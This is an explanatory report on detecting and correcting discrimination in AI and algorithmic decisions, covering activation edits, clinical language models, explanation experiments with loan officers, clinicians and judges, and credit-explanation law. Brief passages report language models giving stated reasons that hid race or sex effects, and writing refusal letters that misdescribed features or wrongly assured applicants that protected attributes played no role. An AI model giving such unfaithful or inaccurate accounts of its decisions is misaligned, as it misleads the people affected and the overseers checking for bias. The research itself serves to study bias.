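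Researchers looked for the part of a model's activations that represents race. They copied numbers from one applicant's activations to another's to find those that had the same effect on the decision as swapping the names. Replacing this part with its average across applicants reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. The part they found for admissions also worked for hiring, but the correction could fail if they reworded the prompt or stated the applicant's race. Instructions were even less reliable, and Gemma's hiring bias more than doubled when they told it not to discriminate.

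The two studies used different models. They also used different methods, since Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, while Nguyen and Tan looked for race at particular layers and tokens. Either difference might explain why one correction transferred to new prompts better than the other. An employer would have to test the edit on the prompts it uses, and test it again whenever it changes them.

Internal measurements can also reveal differences that don't show in a model's answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) compared sentences from self-described experts and beginners to find a direction for expertise in the model's activations. When someone mentioned their race or gender while asking a work question, the model's activation moved along this direction, although the reading level of its answer hardly changed. In a hiring test, pushing Gemma-2-2B's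 activations towards "beginner" cut its hiring rate from 49.6% to 24.8%, and pushing them towards "expert" raised it to 74.6%.

This shows that the direction can affect hiring, but the researchers chose how far to shift the model along it, so the figures don't show how much the shift caused by a mention of race would change a real decision. An auditor who finds such a shift has a reason to test more kinds of decision, but has not yet found discrimination.

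### Race in clinical language models

Ahsan and Wallace searched for internal features that track race in two Gemma-2 models by running the models on hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, but a single feature helped distinguish Black patients from white ones, with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It was active on the words "African American" and on mentions of conditions that are more common among Black patients, as well as on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

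The researchers then amplified this feature while asking whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying features for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. As in the hiring test, these results measure the effect of amplifying a feature, and the effect of race on ordinary answers could be much smaller.

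Removing the feature worked well on a simple task, in which the models wrote short descriptions of imaginary patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of those patients who were Black.

| Condition | Original | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | After removing the internal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
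| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing internal features related to race largely failed to reduce bias on more realistic tasks. The researchers gave the models patient notes that differed only in the stated race and asked about the risk of the same three conditions. Stating that the patient was Black raised the odds of a "yes" by roughly 16% to 67%. They also asked whether patients in pain should receive medication. Removing every race-related feature, seven in one model and nine in the other, changed the models' preference for "yes" or "no" by at most 2.9%. Telling the models to make no assumptions based on race reduced the racial difference in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

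Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is spread across many internal features in realistic notes and mixed with medical concepts. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found something similar. Replacing activations in one layer at a time readily changed a patient's sex in the generated descriptions, but changing race worked better when the researchers replaced activations in several layers together. If a feature for kidney disease also carries information about race, removing it could make the model worse at medicine. The auditor then has the same problem as with credit history, which is a proxy but is also legitimately useful.

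All these experiments on activations used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they offer little evidence about how well removal would work in the largest commercial models.

### Reasons in prose

Language models can also write reasons for their decisions, which are much easier to read than activations, but these reasons did not reveal the bias in either the hiring or the clinical study. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In the belligerence test, the models stated the patient's race because the prompt required it, then gave other reasons, such as stress and anxiety.

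A lender might instead use a conventional model to make the decision and a language model only to turn the SHAP values into a letter. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested this with five language models. They took 100 unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, on credit, employee turnover, school performance and law school. The language models received each person's SHAP values and details, and wrote explanations of up to 250 words.

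Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described whether a feature had helped or hurt the person 98.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for GPT-4.1 and 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. Most of the errors were plausible but false claims that a favourable feature was a reason for the refusal. In the employment data, for example, one to five years of experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a weakness in 37 of 39 letters.

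The error affected women more, although it did not depend on the employee's sex, because 53% of women had that much experience, compared with 26% of men. GPT-4o mini described the effect of the most important feature correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. It also misstated some facts, telling employees who had received outside job offers that they had few offers. Such a letter could lead someone to work on the wrong thing or to contest a reason that played no part in the decision.

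More accurate models had a different problem. When the law school data included race, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters to non-white applicants included a statement that protected attributes had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of its letters to white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their rate to 10%. The statements took up space, and disclosing race reduced the share of less important features that the letters to non-white applicants mentioned from 28.0% to 14.7%.

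These statements are also too strong, because the model that made the predictions could still use proxies for race even though race was not one of its inputs. An applicant who reads that race played no role might drop a justified complaint.

Withholding race and other protected attributes from the language model removed most of these differences in content, but not the factual errors. GPT-4o mini invented more values for women and young employees when it did not receive those attributes. Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant differences between groups when they withheld the attributes and used one of the two most accurate models, though samples of 100 could miss small differences.

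Factual errors are at least easy to check for, because a letter's claims can be compared with the SHAP values and the person's records. Van den Bulck and colleagues had another language model extract the claims from each letter, then compared them with the original data. In a manual check of 100 letters, the extraction was entirely correct for 94. A lender could run the same comparison before sending a letter and have a person review any mismatch.

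## Whether explanations help people make fairer decisions

Many models only make recommendations, and a loan officer, judge or doctor makes the decision. A biased model then does harm only if that person follows its recommendation. An explanation might help the person to judge that the model is unfair, to overrule it, and to overrule it in the right cases. Experiments show that people can do any one of these without the others.

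Suppose a model recommends refusing ten women, four of whom would repay. A loan officer who distrusts the model and approves five of the ten at random will, on average, approve two who would repay and three who would default. This narrows the approval gap between men and women but adds more mistakes than it corrects. An officer who could recognise the four who would repay would narrow the gap almost as much without approving anyone who would default.

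### Loan decisions with a biased model

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. Each participant saw two rounds of ten profiles, with a model's prediction for each. The profiles came from a real lending website, but the researchers added an invented gender or university. They assigned genders so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time, then trained models on these records. In each round, the model predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

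Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the university instead, which was sometimes a women's college and so served as a proxy for gender. In both groups, some people also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that decision-makers should keep this ratio above 80%. Some of the people who saw universities also learned which ones were mostly female.

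The table shows how each addition changed people's agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the model was fair to both genders. It also shows the change in the ratio of women's approval rate to men's in people's own decisions. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| What the researchers added | Source of bias | Change in fairness rating | Change in approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Gender | −0.89* | −0.13* |
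| Explanations | College | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosure of the bias, to people with explanations | Gender | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Disclosure of the bias, to people with explanations | College | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Disclosure of the bias and the women's colleges, to people with explanations | College | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Disclosure of the bias and the women's colleges, to people without explanations | College | −0.42* | +0.06 |
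| Explanations and disclosure of the bias, compared with neither | Gender | −1.01* | +0.01 |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with none of them | College | −0.46* | +0.03 |

Explanations alone helped people notice the bias when the chart included gender, but not when it included the college. The approval rate for women was lower among people who saw explanations, by 13 percentage points when the chart included gender and by 7 when it included the college. Even people who could see that the model was unfair moved closer to its recommendations.

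Participants' written comments suggest how this happened. Some saw that a women's college counted against an applicant and concluded that she "didn't go to a good college". One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased. Another, who knew the model was biased, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

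The disclosures largely reversed the harm from the explanations. When people with explanations learned about both the bias and the women's colleges, they approved 10 points more women. But their approval ratio was only 0.03 higher than that of people who received neither explanations nor disclosures, with a margin of error of about 0.07. Lenders that already show explanations to their staff therefore have good reason to add disclosures, but the study gives other lenders little reason to introduce both.

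Even the benefit of disclosure is somewhat uncertain. Goyal and colleagues compared the same people before and after disclosure, and everyone received some form of it, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. Participants had also just read that they should follow the 80% rule, and some may have approved more women to comply.

Whether the explanations made decisions worse depends on how one interprets the repayment gap between men and women in the invented records. People with explanations were 2 to 4 points more accurate because women in these records repaid less often. Goyal and colleagues intended that gap to imitate past discrimination, in which case people scored higher by repeating it. If the gap were real, people who followed the explanations would be forecasting better, and the question would be whether a lender should aim for demographic parity at all.

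Participants' decisions were closer to parity than the model's in every condition, so human involvement did some good. The explanations reduced that benefit.

### More overruling without better judgement

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) distinguished useful from harmful overruling of a model's recommendations. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher, with a bonus for each correct answer. A model recommended an answer for each biography. It was right about eight, and its six errors followed gender stereotypes: it labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

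One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw LIME explanations that highlighted influential words. For one of these groups, the explanations came from a model that used words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "students", and for the other, from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "she" and "husband". The researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so every participant received the same recommendations.

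Neither kind of explanation improved accuracy, which was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words. People who saw gendered words overruled the model more often than those who saw job-related words. But they overruled both correct and incorrect recommendations, and the ratio of useful to harmful overruling did not improve.

Highlighting gendered words nevertheless narrowed the gap in errors between women and men from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors. With the highlights, they made this mistake less often for women but more often for men. An employer that measured only the gap would conclude that the explanations had helped people spot the model's mistakes, when they had only shifted errors from women to men.

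The job-related highlights instead widened the gap, although the recommendations were just as stereotyped. Participants gave the model with these highlights an average fairness score of 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 for the model with gendered highlights. This is a serious problem for a lender or employer whose model relies on proxies, because an explanation full of relevant-looking features can make staff less likely to question the model.

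Participants who rated the model least fair overruled 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it most fair overruled 31%. Schoeffer and colleagues found no link between these ratings and participants' ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so they may have rated the model as unfair partly because they had disagreed with it.

Opinions about a system's fairness also depend on how it is presented. Goyal and colleagues review an experiment by Binns and co-workers that compared four styles of explanation and found that none was clearly best. In a follow-up by Dodge and co-workers, showing similar cases helped people notice unequal treatment, while describing each feature's influence made them more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to call it fair. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people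 object less to a model's use of race or sex after learning that removing these features can harm disadvantaged groups. A change in opinion after an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the system is fair or unfair.

### Doctors and biased diagnoses

Most of these participants had no professional experience of the task. Clinicians have more knowledge to draw on when challenging a model, but *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) found that a biased model misled them too.

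The randomised study involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

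The biased models made systematic errors tied to patients' traits. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80.

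| Help given to clinicians | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They could have made matters slightly worse or prevented more than half of the loss. The study does not prove that explanations were useless, but it shows that clinicians could not rely on them to cancel the effect of a biased model.

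Jabbour and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy, not a disparity between groups of patients. Their result is still relevant to discrimination because a model that misdiagnoses older people would harm that group if doctors followed it. However, a heatmap is harder to interpret than a bar labelled "age". A doctor has to notice the highlighted bone, connect it with the patient's age, and realise that the model is using age as a shortcut for diagnosing pneumonia. The doctor might react differently if told that the model had added 30 points because the patient was 82.

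*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports another medical experiment, though it did not test for bias. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The model's suggestions influenced them strongly, but adding the importance of each feature did not increase that influence. Doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not match the effect on their prescriptions, so a hospital cannot evaluate explanations just by asking its staff whether they like them.

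The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, then to 88.5% with heatmaps, but the second increase was not significant.

### Judges, bankers and recruiters

Researchers studying courts have mostly looked at risk scores without explanations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, in which some judges received a score called the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judges' decisions or later arrests. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports finding no other experiment of this kind with fully public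 data.

Judges who receive this score follow its recommendation about 70% of the time, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026). That figure does not show how much the score influences them, because a judge may have made the same decision without it. To learn whether an explanation prevented discrimination, a court would have to compare decisions made with and without the explanation for each racial group.

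Even in a proper trial, the results of such comparisons can depend on the study's design. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* modelled judges who respond differently to a warning depending on how many high-risk defendants they have already seen. Under that assumption, the measured effect of a score depends on how researchers assign cases to judges. The estimates were most stable for white men and especially sensitive to the design for non-white women.

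*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges in Virginia followed sentencing scores to some extent. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient to young defendants with high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The judges were presumably acting on a moral view about youth as well as correcting forecasts. Counting how often they overruled the score would not separate these two reasons.

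Some judges seem to know when to disagree with an algorithm. *Man and machine* reports on a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges with aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses did little to predict misconduct. With so few judges, this evidence is only suggestive, but it points to a limit of feature attributions, which show how the model used its inputs. A good judge may overrule the model because of information it was never given.

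Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with a model's advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory model as one designed to be fair. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, because the professionals had biases of their own. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, which matters because the law sometimes treats human review as a safeguard.

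### A favourable result for parole decisions

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, which tested charts showing how far a model favoured one ethnic group and how much each feature contributed to the difference. Forty-eight American adults, half Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from adapted COMPAS records. They worked without advice, with advice, and with advice plus a chart.

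The paper reports that the charts significantly reduced racial and sex differences in participants' decisions. But participants made only 8 decisions without advice, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts, and large gaps arise by chance with so few decisions. With four Black and four white candidates, one more mistake about either group changes the accuracy gap by 25 percentage points.

The last column below shows the average gap we would expect from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, which is roughly the accuracy in all three conditions.

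| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| Advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| Advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The reported gaps are all slightly smaller than chance alone would produce. The researchers say they ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but judging by the table, there appears to have been one. The experiment gives little reason to think the charts reduced bias. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem.

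The study also reports that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% without advice to 63% with the charts, but this benefit is doubtful too. Half of the candidates reoffended, so anyone who judged them with 60% accuracy must have been right in more than half of their refusals. The 45% average probably reflects how the study handled participants who refused very few people.

The researchers also generated both the advice and the charts artificially, so the charts could not help anyone work out which recommendations were wrong. Any true improvement would have come from making people more careful. Participants found the system harder to use with the charts, rating its usability 65.2 out of 100 instead of 75.8. Showing bias directly is still a reasonable idea, but it needs a test with a real model and informative charts.

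### Why explanations persuade

An explanation can make a recommendation more convincing without helping anyone check it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they let a person verify the answer. Anyone can check a path that a model highlights through a maze by following it, but a judge who is shown the features behind a prediction that someone will reoffend still cannot tell whether the prediction is true.

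In a review of experiments on 29 tasks, a person and a model together did better than either alone in the five tasks where the explanation let the person verify the model's prediction. In the other 24, which included pretrial detention, lending and several tests of predicting reoffending, explanations brought no clear benefit of this kind. In three of those 24, the person and model together did better than either alone, but this also happened when people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence.

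The pattern fits the argument well, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, which makes a good fit easier. The studies also measured performance rather than fairness. The argument does account for the hiring and loan experiments, because a participant who saw that a model had counted a women's college against an applicant had no way to find out whether the applicant would repay the loan.

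People who cannot check a recommendation may judge it by whether its reasons sound sensible. Someone who already expects teachers to be women will find support in a highlighted word such as "students". If the reasons clash with their expectations, people may explain the difference away, like the participants who decided that an unfamiliar college must be a bad one. Seeing the answer first can also anchor people to it, so they look for reasons to agree. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that conveyed no information about the model produced about as much trust as real ones.

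Goyal and colleagues summarise an experiment by Xinru Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing. Explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions, and the effect continued after the researchers took away both the model and its explanations. An organisation that withdraws a biased system may therefore still have to correct the habits of its staff.

The wider evidence is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. Attempts to help people do this, including explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the review provides little evidence about what experienced loan officers or judges would do.

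### Designs that might work better

An explanation could include facts that the decision-maker can check. A loan officer can verify an applicant's income or check whether the model recorded her career gap correctly, but not whether she will default. The software could also show the officer whether switching the applicant's recorded sex changes the recommendation. For a proxy such as attendance at a women's college, the officer would need the disclosures that Goyal and colleagues tested.

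Officers also need information about groups, because nobody can see a disparity in one application. Goyal and colleagues note that their participants judged applicants one at a time, which made it hard to decide which women most deserved a different result. A lender could instead show officers each group's approval rate and let them review borderline refusals side by side. Comparing those applicants might help officers choose the strongest ones instead of approving more women at random. Neither of the main experiments on fairness tested this approach.

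Asking people to record their own decision before they see the model's might reduce anchoring. An auditor could also compare each person's first and final decisions to see what the model changed. But a first decision can also be biased, and recording it takes time that a busy court or hospital may not have.

Making explanations more appealing is a poor goal in itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 118 non-experts preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. These explanations improved understanding, trust and satisfaction more than LIME did. People who understand a biased model better could find the bias, but they would be less likely to act on it if they also trusted the model more.

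If an organisation can change the model, correcting biased recommendations is a safer first step than asking staff to detect them. The European professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often, and the fair advice led to less gender bias. An organisation that buys a model it cannot change may have to depend more on its staff. It should then test any explanation on cases with known outcomes and count, for each group, the mistakes that staff correct and the new ones they make.

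## What the law requires lenders, courts and hospitals to explain

Organisations can usually choose whether to show explanations to their own staff, but since the 1970s American law has given people who are refused credit a right to the lender's reasons. Defendants can often learn much less about their risk scores, and patients may never hear that a model scored them.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

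The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that denies an application to give the applicant its principal reasons or say that they can ask for them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an existing account or worsens its terms. Lenders generally have 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of their decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the regulation under the act. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored. A lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the letter has to include it. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must come from the model if the applicant failed at the scoring stage,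 or from what the loan officer reviewed if the officer made the decision.

However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can give "length of residence" as a reason to someone who recently moved, without adding that the period was too short.

Congress added this duty in 1976 partly on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the duty mainly deters disparate treatment. A lender that marked applicants down for their race would have to admit it or lie, but one whose model relies on a proxy for race can write a truthful letter that mentions only the proxy.

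In the town with two postcodes, everyone knows who lives where, so an honest letter that gave "postcode" as the reason would probably make people suspicious, but one that gave "length of credit history" would not, even if that feature accounted for most of a racial gap.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. Lenders could not excuse a failure to give those reasons by saying they did not understand their own model. A footnote warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

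In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the circular along with 66 other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave general reasons, including a policy of issuing guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. The notice did not include an argument that complex models deserve an exemption. The act, the regulation and the commentary on refusal reasons still apply, so lenders that use machine learning must give applicants accurate reasons. But lenders no longer have the circular's guidance on what that means for post-hoc explanations, and the CFPB has said it will enforce less.

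### Turning attributions into reasons

A lender with a simple points table can read the reasons for a refusal off the table. For more complex models, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a version of the Shapley calculation in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. It compares the refused applicant with a single reference profile that the model would approve, and divides the difference in predicted risk, measured in log-odds, among the features. The lender then reports the features, or groups of related features, with the largest shares.

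The choice of reference can affect which reason comes first. Suppose the lender with the invented formula (2 × income + credit history − 3 × career gap) approves scores of 18 or more. It refuses a woman who has an income of $50,000, eight years of credit history and a six-month career gap, because she scores 16.5. The table shows how each feature moves her score relative to three possible references.

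| Reference | Income | Credit history | Career gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of applicants who only just passed ($51,000, 8.6 years, 0.1 years) | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | Career gap |
| Average of all applicants ($47,500, 9 years, 0.3 years) | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | Credit history |
| One strong applicant ($70,000, 10 years, no gap) | −4.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | Income |

The official commentary gives the first two comparisons as examples of acceptable methods, and it also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results. The third, comparison with very high values, could fail that test, although Nair and colleagues describe it as common practice. This lender could list all three features. A lender with dozens of features has to leave most of them out, and the reference helps determine which ones it lists.

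If the woman spent those six months on maternity leave, a letter that listed her career gap first would give her grounds to ask about sex discrimination, while one that mentioned only her income would not.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how the main reason for a refusal depends on the reference, meaning the people a refused applicant is compared with. They compared refused applicants first with a random sample of people who had only just passed, and then with the people in that just-passing group whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. This switch changed the main reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the simulation's true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7%.

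One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on an account and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When she was compared with the random sample, her late payments were the main reason for the refusal. The similar applicants had all paid late too, but used only 27% of their credit on average, so comparing her with them made her use of credit the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, and real records might give a lower figure than 32%. But both comparison groups came from applicants near the pass mark, so a lender could follow the spirit of the first official method and still have considerable freedom over what it puts in its letters.

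Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark, because the letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. They are less sure that Shapley values are the right way to rank the reasons. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to the log-odds of default only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5.

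The Shapley rule splits the 4 equally, so each of the first two factors gets 2. A letter limited to two reasons would therefore list late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit use figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the credit use figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a problem. If two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which calculation to use. A lender could reduce the risk of omitting a factor by running both and reporting any factor that ranks high on either.

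### The ban on lending discrimination in December 2026

The duty to give reasons is separate from the ban on discrimination, and a lender can comply with one while breaking the other. The CFPB's April 2026 rule narrowed the ban by removing disparate impact from the regulation, but the ban still covers disparate treatment.

According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the same rule stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes. Lenders had used these programmes to reach groups with poor access to credit, so they lose one way to remedy a disparity they find in their own decisions.

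The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the rule, but adopted it as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the lawsuit that the National Consumer Law Center announced. It is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the act, so a lender that stopped testing for disparate impact would be taking a legal risk.

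Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction since an April 2025 executive order made disparate impact a low priority for them. The Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate impact claims in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. The framework has components on compliance, testing and documentation, but none on fair lending or refusal letters (OCC, 2026). Better Markets, an advocacy group, complained that the framework ignores the risk of discrimination when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*,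 2026). An examiner could still raise fair lending under compliance. But the framework is written for examiners, so a refused applicant could not use it to demand an explanation.

Two other legal options remain. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, still allows disparate impact claims. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) proposes using laws against unfair business practices to challenge discriminatory algorithms. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The test doesn't require proof of intent, and a refused applicant could hardly have avoided a proxy she didn't know about.

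States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. She alleged that the company's model used the average default rate of former students at an applicant's college, that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested the model for such effects. She also alleged that some refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons. No court ruled on these claims.

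A refused applicant might have learned from an accurate letter that her college counted against her, but only a comparison of many applicants could show that this hurt Black and Hispanic borrowers more than others.

### Europe's right to an explanation

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a more general right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A dispute over a phone contract worth ten euros a month established what this includes. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she asked how the company had reached it.

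On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision, so that the person affected can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every computational step would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026).

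The Court suggested that a company could tell people how much a change in their data would have altered the result. This would be easy for the woman who scored 16.5, who would have reached 18 with $7,500 more income, another year and a half of credit history, or no career gap. SHAP values would not reliably show this, so the company would have to rerun the model with changed data.

Such an answer could expose direct use of a protected attribute. If the model took sex as an input, the company could report whether a man with the same record would have received a different result. But the Court's suggestion concerns the data the company used. If that data did not include sex, the company would have no entry for sex to change, and the proxies for sex would stay the same.

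The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court held that a credit agency that only supplies a score is still making such a decision if the score plays a determining role in whether the lender grants credit.

A newer right, in the revised Consumer Credit Directive, has applied since 20 November 2026 and has a lower threshold. A borrower can ask for a clear explanation, for a person to intervene, and for a review of the decision if assessing her involved automated processing of personal data.

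Article 86 of the AI Act covers more fields, including recruitment, credit, and life and health insurance. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the act as adopted in 2024, this article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for listed high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The scope of Article 86 depends on those rules, so postponing them could mean that the right applies to few decisions even after it takes effect.

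None of these rights entitles an applicant to see how the system treated other people. A woman could learn exactly why a lender refused her and still not know whether it had approved men with weaker records.

### Risk scores in court

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered whether a judge could use a COMPAS score in sentencing when the developer would not reveal how the tool weighted its inputs. Eric Loomis argued that the secrecy violated his right to due process, because he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

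The court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the inputs, which came from his own answers and public records, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score.

The court also required reports that contain a COMPAS score to warn judges in writing that the developer keeps the weights secret and that some studies have questioned whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. The warning covers disparities between groups, which is unusual for a duty to explain, but it doesn't give the size of the disparity or indicate whether it affects the defendant. Goyal and colleagues tested more specific warnings on loan decisions and found little overall benefit.

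A defendant who sees only the inputs to his score can correct a wrong number of arrests, but he needs the formula to find out whether his age added more to the score than his record did. Even Rudin and colleagues could only estimate the effect of age without access to the formula.

Idaho went much further in 2019 with a law on pretrial tools, which estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. The law opens the documents and data used to build and validate these tools to public inspection, auditing and testing. A defendant can review the calculations behind his score, and developers can't claim trade secrecy to block him in a criminal case.

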